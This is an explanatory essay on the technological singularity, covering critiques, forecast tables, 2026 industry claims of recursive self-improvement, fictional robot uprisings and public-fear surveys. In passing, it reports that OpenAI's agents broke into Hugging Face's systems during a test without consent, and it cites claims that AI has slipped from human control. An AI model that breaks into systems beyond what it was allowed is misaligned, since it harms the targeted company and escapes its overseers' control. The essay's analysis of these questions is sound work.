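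Searle's argument matters much more to Kurzweil's belief that his father will be back. USC traces Kurzweil's interest in future technology to his father's death, and quotes Kurzweil as saying that a person is "a mind file". If Searle is right, running that file would produce something that talks like Kurzweil's father but has no experiences.

The physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that there is a limit to what machines can do. He used a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931, which shows that any consistent set of mechanical rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves at least one true statement that the rules can't prove. Penrose thought that a human mathematician can see that this statement is true, so human thought must go beyond anything a computer can do. He suggested that the brain relies on undiscovered physics.

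The argument is weak because it assumes that the rules are consistent. The statement is true only if the rules never produce a contradiction, and nobody could check that for rules as complicated as those a brain might follow. Mathematicians also make mistakes, so they may not be consistent themselves. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky mentions the standard response to such arguments, which is to ask why they don't rule out humans as well. If brains do use unknown physics, engineers might one day use it too.

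Mathematics also offers little evidence of a practical limit in 2026. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected after losing any one link has a set of loops that together use each link exactly twice. If the proof is sound, Gödel's theorem did not prevent a computer from solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

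### Giving machines too much credit

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual-reality pioneer, thought believers in the singularity overrated machines and underrated people. In "One Half a Manifesto" (2000), he observed that software seemed to get slower and more bloated as hardware improved. That was a fair complaint about most programs at the time, but AI software has since become more efficient.

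Jaron Lanier argued in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010) that when a computer seems intelligent, the machine may have improved, or people may have lowered their standards to make it look good. He has also stressed how much AI depends on hidden human work. A translation program, for instance, learns from many translations by people who usually get no credit or payment for this use.

Lanier's warning is a good reason to distrust impressions of how intelligent a chatbot is. It applies less to tests with right answers, because a false proof is still false if people lower their standards. A machine that learns from people can also later surpass them. After President Trump urged the United Nations to call advanced AI "super intelligence", Sinha (2026) made a related complaint in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, arguing that such words distort how people understand these systems, whether they expect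 rogue minds or a utopia.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the singularity an urban legend in a 2015 essay. He granted that it was possible in principle but thought the real danger was that people would give "basically clueless machines" authority far beyond their competence. People would depend on these machines, lose the skills to check them, and treat them as colleagues rather than tools.

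AI systems are much less clueless than they were in 2015, but this may make the danger Dennett described worse. People check a system less often when it is usually right, so they are less likely to catch its mistakes. This danger can exist without a singularity, but it doesn't make one less likely, and a society that had stopped checking its machines would struggle to notice one starting.

### How quickly can society change?

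The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus on what happens after a technology is invented. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they argued that AI may transform the world but is "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and that people should not treat it as a separate species. They also called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

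Narayanan and Kapoor separate AI progress into three stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people and institutions adopt those products and change their habits around them. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and work routines. In medicine and other fields where mistakes can kill, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to lag decades behind what AI can do.

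Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't rely on AI being weak. In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan stresses the big gap between models and products, and warns that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. The essay gives the example of a sepsis-prediction program that did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) told readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them that they might have misunderstood the argument. By the same logic, Astra's scores don't refute it.

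Most of the evidence on adoption, including the survey of executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, supports the skeptics. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) says he thinks people are adopting generative AI in the most normal way imaginable, and he calls the process boring.

However, an intelligence explosion could begin without wide adoption. AI laboratories are the first users of AI research tools and can adopt them within days. Slow adoption elsewhere would reduce the laboratories' revenue, but it would not directly stop AI from improving AI. Adoption should therefore look ordinary whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

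Institutions can delay only the uses of AI that need their consent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test, though Hugging Face had not agreed to use them. The argument that AI will spread slowly is a strong reason to doubt that a laboratory breakthrough would remake the whole economy within months, but a much weaker reason to doubt that the breakthrough will happen or that it could do harm before society was ready.

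### Is it a religion?

The jokes about a "rapture for nerds" have a scholarly counterpart in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), in which Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world. In both, a flawed world gives way to a perfect one, where people live forever in new and better bodies. Kurzweil's hope of seeing his father again fits this pattern closely. Some believers welcome the comparison. Lincoln Cannon, who answered Allen in 2011, helped found the Mormon Transhumanist Association.

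The resemblance is real, but like the jokes, it doesn't show that the belief is false. Fear of nuclear war also involves a sudden end of the world brought on by human failings, yet nuclear weapons exist. The pattern also fits Kurzweil better than Good, whose argument is based on what a machine could design and includes no promise of eternal life.

Still, if many people would hope for a singularity whatever the evidence, the number of believers and their confidence are weak evidence that it will happen. Kurzweil's wish to defeat death gives readers a reason to check his assumptions about the brain with particular care, because that is where a hopeful guess could most easily be mistaken for a measurement.

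## When was it supposed to happen, and has it begun?

Many of the dates given for the singularity are for something that would come before it, such as a fast enough computer or a machine as capable as a person. The table lists the best-known dates.

| Who | Written in | Date given | What was due | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | more likely than not by 2000 | an ultraintelligent machine | missed |
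| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 | a supercomputer with the brain's raw processing power | came true, by his estimate of the brain |
| Vinge | 1993 | 2005 to 2030 | greater-than-human intelligence | open |
| Moravec | 1999 | about 2040 | robots as intelligent as people | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2029 | AI as intelligent as a person | open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | 2045 | the singularity itself | open |

Only Good's date has clearly failed. Supercomputers met Moravec's first date, passing his estimate of the brain's power (about ten trillion operations a second) well before 2010, but nobody had the software to make them think like a person.

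Besides giving a range of dates, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. Telling the Future, a forecaster's newsletter, points out that this deadline passed only a few years ago. If superhuman AI arrives before 2030, Vinge's forecast will have been very good for someone writing when few people had used the web.

Most people who predicted AI did worse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for "How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. Bostrom has called two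 decades a "sweet spot" for such forecasts, near enough to get attention but far enough away to leave time for breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe.

### What forecasters expect now

Current forecasts mostly concern AGI, which would be only the first of Chalmers's three steps to superintelligence. Forecasters also define AGI so differently that their dates can't be compared directly.

In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. When AI Impacts asked instead when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so most of that 69-year gap probably comes from the wording. Forecasts that shift by decades when the question is rephrased are not precise.

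The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026. It counted AI as AGI only if it could beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other questions. Both groups' dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts gave that about an 80% chance, so their median date without the assumption would be later.

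Metaculus, a website where anyone can post forecasts, has two questions about AGI. The easier one requires a single system that can pass a Turing test, score well on a college-entrance mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The harder one also requires the system to assemble a model car.

The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. It defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. Of the researchers, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years.

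| Forecast | What has to happen | Median or 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | every occupation becomes fully automatable | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters, 2026 | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
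| Metaculus, July 2026 | the easier set of tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | the harder set, with the model car | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | AI matches a trained person on a wide range of tasks | by 2031 |

Some of these dates fit the pattern Armstrong and Sotala described, in which forecasters often put AI about two decades away. Kurzweil's 2029 prediction from 2005, AI Impacts' 2047 estimate from 2023 and the expert panel's 2050 estimate from 2026 were all 24 years away when published. This is a reason to doubt the dates, but it doesn't prove them wrong. If forecasters were always saying "in about two decades" out of habit, the expected date would also get a year later every year, and AI Impacts found it rapidly getting earlier.

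The shorter forecasts have their own problems. Cybernews polled a small group online, and people with strong views may have been more willing to answer. Of its respondents, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental discovery, a surprisingly large share when two-thirds expected AGI by 2031 or thought it was already here. However, the Forecasting Research Institute has warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent test results.

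AGI might arrive without causing an intelligence explosion, so AI Impacts has also asked researchers about a version of Good's argument, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In the survey it published with academic colleagues in 2017, 29% thought this argument was likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and the rest gave it about an even chance. In 2023, a majority of researchers who answered the same question gave the argument at least about an even chance. Opinion seems to have moved toward Good's view, though the question doesn't specify when AI would take over the research.

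### Who said that it had begun?

In 2026 several AI industry leaders said that the singularity had started or was close, though they did not all mean the same thing by the term.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended the opening show of Google's developer conference on May 19 by saying, "We're at the foothills of the singularity." A few hours later, he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that by "singularity" he meant "the era that we're in". He felt that it began in 2026 because AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, were starting to work and AI was speeding up parts of science and mathematics. This is a modest claim, because he was naming the present period and placing the steepest changes in the future.

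On July 22, Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." He was replying to a post about recent advances that mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*. Musk didn't define the word. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, notes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk had said much the same in January and had made such remarks as far back as 2017. Because Musk has been saying this for years, his July post is little evidence that the singularity happened then.

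Three days after Musk's post, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the *Relentless* podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." He had been more careful in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", where he described AI's help with AI research as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". As Shivam's *AI singularity explained* points out, Altman distinguished this from a system rewriting its own code with no human involved. Fortune (2025) took the essay to mean that Altman expects a slow takeoff.

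Altman also predicted in his essay that 2026 would likely bring systems that could work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots able to do tasks in the real world. The first prediction has arguably come true. In July 2026 an AI from Anthropic helped produce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old problem in algebra, and a mathematician at Imperial College London called it "a big day" after the result was verified. However, Altman describes a gentle singularity, in which each step becomes routine as it arrives, and this hardly fits the usual definition of a singularity.

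The most considered claim came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meetings in Bangkok on October 17. He defined the singularity as a time when AI advances science and technology so fast that people find it hard to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". Clark published the text in his newsletter, *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026).

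His evidence was that AI had recently proposed solutions to famous mathematical problems, designed viruses from scratch, found candidate drugs and operated laboratory equipment remotely. These examples support his claim that AI can contribute at the frontier of science. But his definition concerns the pace of science as a whole, and he only predicted that this would speed up "in the coming years". He also noted that research productivity has been falling for half a century. A list of successes can't show that this decline has reversed, because someone could have compiled an impressive list in any of those fifty years.

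Clark gave one figure for the economy, from an extreme scenario modeled by Anthropic's economists. In it, US output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030, up from $30.8 trillion, Asianet Newsable reports. Output would grow a little over 9% a year, a rate no large rich country has sustained for long, and would double in about eight years. Growth in this "singularity-esque" scenario is still much slower than in Hanson's next growth mode, in which the economy would double within three months.

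### What the speakers stood to gain

All four men lead companies whose value depends on how much people expect from AI. Hassabis was closing a product show when he spoke. Musk's SpaceX, which now owns the maker of the Grok models, had sold shares to the public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* gives that figure and reports that Anthropic was aiming for more than double its May valuation of $965 billion. OpenAI had filed confidentially in June to go public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. Kurzweil has an interest too. Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) lists him as an adviser to Subsense, a company working on the kind of brain-computer link his 2045 forecast depends on.

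These interests are a good reason not to take the announcements on trust, but they don't all encourage bold claims. A company about to sell shares also wants to look stable and well run. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus Anthropic published in October, the blogger Zvi thought the company was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible and was playing down the danger. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, had as much to gain from excitement as anyone. He said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, yet he dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*.

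The critics have a stake in the answer too. Marcus has a public bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about what AI will be able to do, and he used the items in that bet to judge whether the singularity had arrived.

### How researchers answered

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, doubted that even Altman believed it. Shivam reports the reasoning Russell gave Business Insider. Altman had said only the month before that AI might be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028. If AI won't be doing a significant fraction of the research until then, it can hardly be speeding up that research uncontrollably in July 2026. This seems to me the most damaging reply to Altman, because it relies only on assumptions he shares.

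Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, said, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems don't keep learning from their work. He compared using one to working with a brilliant new recruit who is always on their first day. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) also answers no, arguing that AI can't yet learn as it goes or make itself smarter.

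The lack of learning is a handicap, but it doesn't rule out Good's loop, because a machine can design a better one without changing itself. An AI that forgets each day's work could still help train a successor that starts out more capable.

Ajay Agrawal, an economist at the University of Toronto, objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and get their purposes from people. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. These are good points about whether AI has escaped human control, but they matter less to an intelligence explosion, which doesn't require machines to want anything. In Shivam's account of the replies, only James Barrat, who has written books about the dangers of AI, agreed with Altman. He thought the Hugging Face break-in showed that AI had already "slipped from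 our control".

Marcus considered several definitions of the singularity and found that none applied. People can still switch AI off, they haven't merged with it, and by his count current systems can do no more than two of ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. He also pointed to companies that had boasted of replacing workers with AI and were quietly hiring again. The rehiring is good evidence against an age of abundance, but it is little help in judging what happens inside AI laboratories. Marcus doubts that a singularity will come this decade and thought Hassabis's "foothills" was the safer word.

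### Is change accelerating?

If "singularity" means accelerating change, the case that it has begun is strongest in AI itself. METR's time horizons rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase, or a doubling about every three months. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 was more than six months, so progress on this measure sped up.

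Whether it is still speeding up is much less clear. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, including one of 4 to 4.5 months from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that relies heavily on METR's data. METR has too few long tasks to measure the best systems well, and regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that ceiling in the spring, so the best-known measure of acceleration was no longer exact by the time Musk and Altman made their announcements.

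The release dates of Anthropic's frontier models briefly fit a hyperbolic pattern. Shivam, using figures from Forbes, reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next frontier model, then 73. Each gap was about 40% as long as the one before. If that had continued, the next gaps would have been 29, 12 and 5 days, and infinitely many models would have appeared within about seven weeks. Instead, the gap averaged roughly 60 days across 2026. Companies also choose what counts as a new model, so shorter gaps need not mean faster progress.

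Outside AI, the acceleration is hard to find. Most of the executives in the survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity, and Clark offered no measurement showing that science as a whole had sped up. Software is the most likely exception. Clark says that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But this is the company's own figure, and it measures an input rather than results. Anthropic's engineers reported a productivity gain less than half as large.

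In this sense, AI has been accelerating for at least two years, while the rest of the world has barely begun to accelerate. This fits Kurzweil's view that technology has always accelerated. On that view, the modest version of the singularity idea is a poor basis for claiming that anything began in 2026.

### Can people still see ahead?

Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which prediction fails is harder to test. Bostrom compared the present to falling into a black hole. Someone who crosses its event horizon, the boundary from which nothing returns, notices nothing special. Clark used the same image in the title of his lecture, "Inside the Event Horizon".

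If the comparison is right, it undermines Clark's confidence as much as his critics', because nobody can be sure whether a crossing has happened if it can't be noticed from inside. But the comparison may make the idea look stronger than it is. A failure of prediction should be visible, because forecasters can write down what they expect and see how badly they do.

The rapid rise in scores on Chollet's latest test suggests that some forecasts have become harder. Zvi (2026), in *AI #195*, thought in November that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year if trends continued. A professional forecaster says in *Telling the Future* that they don't know whether a singularity is approaching.

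Disagreement about the present explains part of this. About a fifth of researchers say that AGI already exists and most of the others say it doesn't, but they disagree partly over what the term means. Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* cites a 2025 study of more than 8,000 predictions, in which some forecasters gave human-level AI a roughly 50% chance of arriving within a few decades. This is ordinary uncertainty, much like what people felt about AI before 2026.

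The companies still act as if they can see ahead. Zvi estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its managers may be wrong about what that will buy, but they wouldn't sign such contracts if they thought all their models of the future were worthless. The next few years have become harder to predict, but there is no good evidence yet that they are impossible to predict, as they would be behind Vinge's "opaque wall".

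### Has an intelligence explosion started?

To tell whether the singularity in Good's sense has begun, one would measure how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI. Most of the figures on this come from the companies that sell AI.

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. It also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so an error in the models' judgment could affect both the work and the score.

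Even if the 26% figure is exactly right, Tadepalli's model suggests that it is far from a runaway. If AI could do only 26% of research tasks, unlimited computing power would make research about 2.2 times as fast, compared with about six times at 50%. The index measures something slightly different, since Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, but the calculation shows why the speed of the rise matters more than the present level.

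OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. This too is the company's own assessment. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in.

Two experiments on the quality of AI research gave very different results. In the first, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open-ended problem in AI safety, with a score for how much of the possible improvement they achieved. Shivam reports that two human researchers achieved 23% of it in about a week, while the agents achieved 97%. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

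Kirgis and colleagues ran the second experiment independently of the laboratories and described it in "Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?" (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. This was a test of only two cases, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Still, the contrast between the experiments makes sense. The agents did very well when they were told what success looked like and given a number to raise, but failed when they had to judge what would count as a good answer.

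Good's machine would, by definition, need that judgment too. Anthropic acknowledges that its models still lag well behind in choosing their own goals, and that recursive self-improvement "is not inevitable". An intelligence explosion might begin before machines can do everything, but Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain one.

Many people in the field think this could change soon. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of researchers said recursive self-improvement already existed, and another 21.4% expected it within two years. The poll described a system that helps to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Some of those who said it already existed may have been thinking mainly of the first part of that description, which is true today. In July, over 1,100 researchers at OpenAI,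 Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia asked governments to prepare ways to slow AI development in case automated research began to compound faster than institutions could keep up.

Anthropic's prospectus describes the singularity as something still to be achieved. Outlook India reports its warning that AI-assisted research could make capabilities advance faster than the company can develop safety measures. According to Zvi, the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", his shorthand for achieving recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic's Clark had told the IMF earlier the same month that the singularity was here, but the company was still seeking money from investors to start one in Good's sense of the word.

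## What do people fear about robots and AI, and where do the fears come from?

Writers imagined artificial beings that escape their makers' control long before Good described an intelligence explosion, and many people first come across the idea in a film or a novel. The most famous of these stories have less in common with the singularity than people often think.

### From Frankenstein to the Terminator

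In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein builds a living creature, not a machine, from body parts and abandons it in disgust as soon as it comes to life. The creature is gentle at first and turns to murder only after everyone it meets rejects it. Later it demands a mate. Victor nearly finishes making her, then tears her apart because he fears the pair's descendants would threaten humanity. He fears that his creations could multiply without him, but not that they could improve themselves.

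The English writer Samuel Butler came closer to that idea in "Darwin among the Machines", an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He observed that machines were developing far faster than animals ever had, and predicted that people would become the machines' domestic animals. He recommended destroying every machine immediately, though perhaps not entirely seriously. But in Butler's account people improve the machines, so it lacks the feedback loop that Good described.

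The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.* (1920), a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose brother Josef suggested the name from a Czech word for forced labor. Centauri Dreams' *Robot at 100* (2021) recounts that Čapek later insisted in a letter that his robots were "biological machines", not metal ones. In the play, a factory sells them as cheap workers and later as soldiers, until they rebel and kill every human but one. The robots then face extinction because they can't reproduce and someone has burned the formula for making them. The play is much more about exploited labor than about runaway intelligence of the kind Good described, in which machines design better machines.

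By the 1940s Isaac Asimov was tired of plots in which robots destroy their makers. He called the fear behind them the "Frankenstein complex" and wrote stories in which engineers build safety into robots, as they would into any other tool. Under his Three Laws, a robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and it must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

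Asimov's stories are less reassuring than his laws, because in many of them sensible rules produce behavior that nobody expected. In "Runaround" (1942), where he first stated all three laws, a man casually orders an expensive robot to fetch material from a dangerous pool. The weak order and the robot's strong drive to protect itself balance exactly, so it runs in circles around the pool while the men who need the material nearly die.

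In *The Terminator* (1984), the US military puts a computer network called Skynet in charge of its weapons. Skynet decides that people are a threat and starts a nuclear war, and its robots then hunt the survivors. The Wire's *Thinking Intelligently About Machine Intelligence* cites the film, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Matrix* as examples of the fear of machine takeover in popular art, and considers this one of the crudest ways of thinking about machines. The 1991 sequel includes something like an intelligence explosion, since Skynet learns "at a geometric rate" before it becomes self-aware. Skynet's robots kill some of the victims, but most die because software controls nuclear missiles.

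Disobedient machines in fiction aren't always violent. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction* gives the example of Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, about a supercomputer that stops helping people win wars because it considers war illogical. Its owners lose control of it, but that doesn't seem to put anyone in more danger.

### Four hopes and four fears

*Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) sorts the themes of 300 fictional and nonfictional works into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

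| Hope | What AI would bring | Matching fear | What would go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | much longer lives | Inhumanity | people lose their identity |
| Ease | a life free of work | Obsolescence | people become redundant |
| Gratification | AI that fulfills people's desires | Alienation | people stop needing one another |
| Dominance | power over others | Uprising | AI turns against people |

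Which half of each pair comes true depends on who controls the machine. A machine that does all of someone's work is good for that person if they own it, but disastrous if their employer does. Kurzweil's plan to merge with AI belongs in the top row, and people who find it repellent tend to give the reason in the third column. Only the bottom row describes the kind of threat shown in *The Terminator*.

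Loss of privacy fits best under dominance, as felt by the people being dominated, though it isn't one of the eight themes itself. The machine doesn't have to disobey to cause this fear, since a surveillance system can frighten everyone but its owner most when it works exactly as the owner intends.

A count of themes in stories gives pollsters something to test, but it can't show which dangers are likely, because stories need conflict. For the paper *Scary Robots*, the research agency GfK surveyed a nationally representative sample of just over 1,000 people in the UK about these eight themes. Only two of them, an easier life and a longer one, produced more excitement than concern. A quarter of the respondents thought that AI meant robots, so when pollsters ask about "AI", some people are probably picturing a robot and others a chatbot.

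### Why machines that seem to feel are unsettling

According to an old story, the philosopher René Descartes had a clockwork copy made of his dead daughter, Francine, and took it with him on a voyage to Sweden. Sailors opened its box, and when the figure sat up to greet them, they threw it overboard. Brewminate's *Ancient Dreams of Intelligent Machines* says the story is probably untrue. It still illustrates how a machine can frighten people by seeming alive, even when it hasn't threatened anyone.

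The Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the likeness is close but imperfect, when liking suddenly turns into unease. He called this dip the uncanny valley. The psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner proposed an explanation in "Feeling Robots and Human Zombies" (2012). They distinguished two parts of having a mind: agency (the ability to plan and act) and experience (the ability to feel things such as pain, fear and pleasure). People readily accept that machines have some agency, but Gray and Wegner thought machines become unnerving when they seem to have experience.

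They tested this in three experiments. In one, some participants watched a video of a robot filmed from the front, showing its humanlike face, while others saw the same robot from behind, with its wiring exposed. Those who saw the face found the robot more unnerving and were more likely to think it could feel. In another, which involved no face, participants read about a supercomputer that could feel, one that could plan and act for itself, or one that was simply powerful. The computer with feelings unsettled them most. The last experiment was about people instead of machines. A man who supposedly couldn't feel anything was more disturbing to participants than an ordinary man or one who couldn't plan.

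In the supercomputer experiment, people found the machine that could plan and act for itself less unnerving than the one with feelings, though the first is much closer to Good's ultraintelligent machine. As the replies to Searle showed, an intelligence explosion doesn't need machines that feel anything. Unease about lifelike machines, which a program that designs chips wouldn't trigger, is therefore a poor guide to whether a machine is becoming dangerous.

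A robot's autonomy seems to affect people in a more complicated way. In *Robocalypse?*, Stapels and Eyssel (2021) had 163 German university students read descriptions of a robot with either high or low autonomy. The researchers expected more autonomy to strengthen both good and bad feelings about the robot. The students did report feeling more torn about the more autonomous robot, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for how keen each student was on technology. The students mentioned privacy among the risks, so people may fear both danger and lost privacy from the same robot.

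People may also fear AI more when it is physically close to them. Nextgov's *People Are Scared of Artificial Intelligence For All the Wrong Reasons* (2017) describes a survey for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, in which people were more scared of AI in household devices and self-driving cars than of AI that predicts crime or diagnoses disease. The headline is a little unfair, since a self-driving car can kill its passengers, but a wrong diagnosis can also be fatal, and a wrong crime prediction can send the police to the wrong home.

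### How many people are afraid of robots?

The most cited figure comes from "Fear of Autonomous Robots and Artificial Intelligence" (2017), in which the communication researchers Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee reported that about 26% of Americans had a heightened fear of these technologies. People with this fear also tended to have other fears, such as unemployment and loneliness, and exposure to science fiction helped predict it. The link with science fiction fits the idea that stories spread the fear, but a single survey can't establish this, because people who already worry about robots may watch different films.

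Liang and Lee used the 2015 wave of the Survey of American Fears, which Chapman University in California has run almost every year since 2014. GfK asked a random sample of 1,541 adults to rate 88 possible fears from "not afraid" to "very afraid". According to Chapman University's *America's Top Fears 2015* (2015), 23.9% were afraid or very afraid of robots, 22.2% of artificial intelligence, 25.8% of trusting AI to do work, and 28.9% of robots replacing the workforce.

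Paul McClure, a sociologist at Baylor University, got a much larger number from the same people by classing respondents as "technophobes" if they feared robots, AI and technology they didn't understand. Baylor's *People Afraid of Robots* (2017) reports that more than a third of the sample fit this definition, and that these people were also more likely to have symptoms of anxiety. Estimates of the share of Americans who feared robots or AI in 2015 therefore range from about a fifth to more than a third, depending on how the researcher combined the answers.

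The same data produced the headline *Americans Are More Afraid of Robots Than Death* (Nextgov, 2015). Of those surveyed, 23.9% feared robots, 21.9% feared dying and 33% feared reptiles. The gap between robots and dying is too small to mean much in a sample of that size. The article also reported that 44.6% feared corporate tracking of personal data and 41.4% feared government tracking, so even in 2015 fear of lost privacy was nearly twice as common as fear of robots.

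Europeans viewed robots favorably on average, but became less favorable between 2012 and 2017. In *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, Gnambs and Appel analyzed face-to-face interviews with 80,396 people in 27 European Union countries in 2012, 2014 and 2017. The average general view of robots, on a scale from 0 to 9, fell from 6.20 to 5.79. This was a small change, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and the average stayed well on the positive side. Comfort with having a robot's help at work fell more, from 5.09 to 4.17, with nearly all of the drop after 2014.

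People became very slightly more comfortable with robot surgery even as they turned against some other kinds of robot, although at 3.19 it was still less popular than robots at work. National differences were modest. Of the countries that Gnambs and Appel single out, Denmark was the friendliest to robots and Greece the least friendly. The interviewers first described robots as machines that assist people, with examples such as cleaning and rescuing disaster victims, so respondents were probably not thinking of dangerous robots when they answered.

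Gnambs and Appel suggest that comfort with robots declined because people are drawn to a technology's benefits when it is far off, but give more weight to its drawbacks as it gets closer. This would explain why comfort fell most for robots at work, where people could imagine losing something soon.

### Did fear of AI grow in the Chapman surveys?

The Chapman surveys cover a longer period. This table gives the percentage of Americans who said they were afraid or very afraid in four of those surveys.

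| Fear | 2015 | 2019 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tracking of personal data | 41.4 | 50.0 | 47.9 | 52.7 |
| Corporate tracking of personal data | 44.6 | 52.4 | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Machines replacing workers | 28.9 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 49.2 |
| Technology I don't understand | 19.0 | 21.7 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| Dying | 21.9 | 34.6 | 31.6 | 28.6 |
| Corrupt government officials | 58.0 | 77.2 | 65.2 | 69.1 |

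Fear of tracking rose by about eight points between 2015 and 2019 and has changed little since. Today's chatbots can't have caused most of that increase, because ChatGPT didn't appear until late 2022. Fear of machines replacing workers kept rising, though Chapman changed the wording from "robots" in 2015 to "computers" in 2019 and "AI" in 2024.

Even the early rise in fear of tracking may have had little to do with privacy, because Americans reported more fear of many things over those years, including death. Ed Day, one of the survey's sociologists, said that "Americans are more afraid of everything" (Chapman University, 2024). *America's Top Fears 2019* (Sheth, 2019) dates the jump to the years after Donald Trump's election in 2016. GfK collected the survey's first three waves, and another firm, SSRS, took over from the fourth, in 2017 (Chapman University, 2025). Some of the reported increase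 could have come from this change of pollster.

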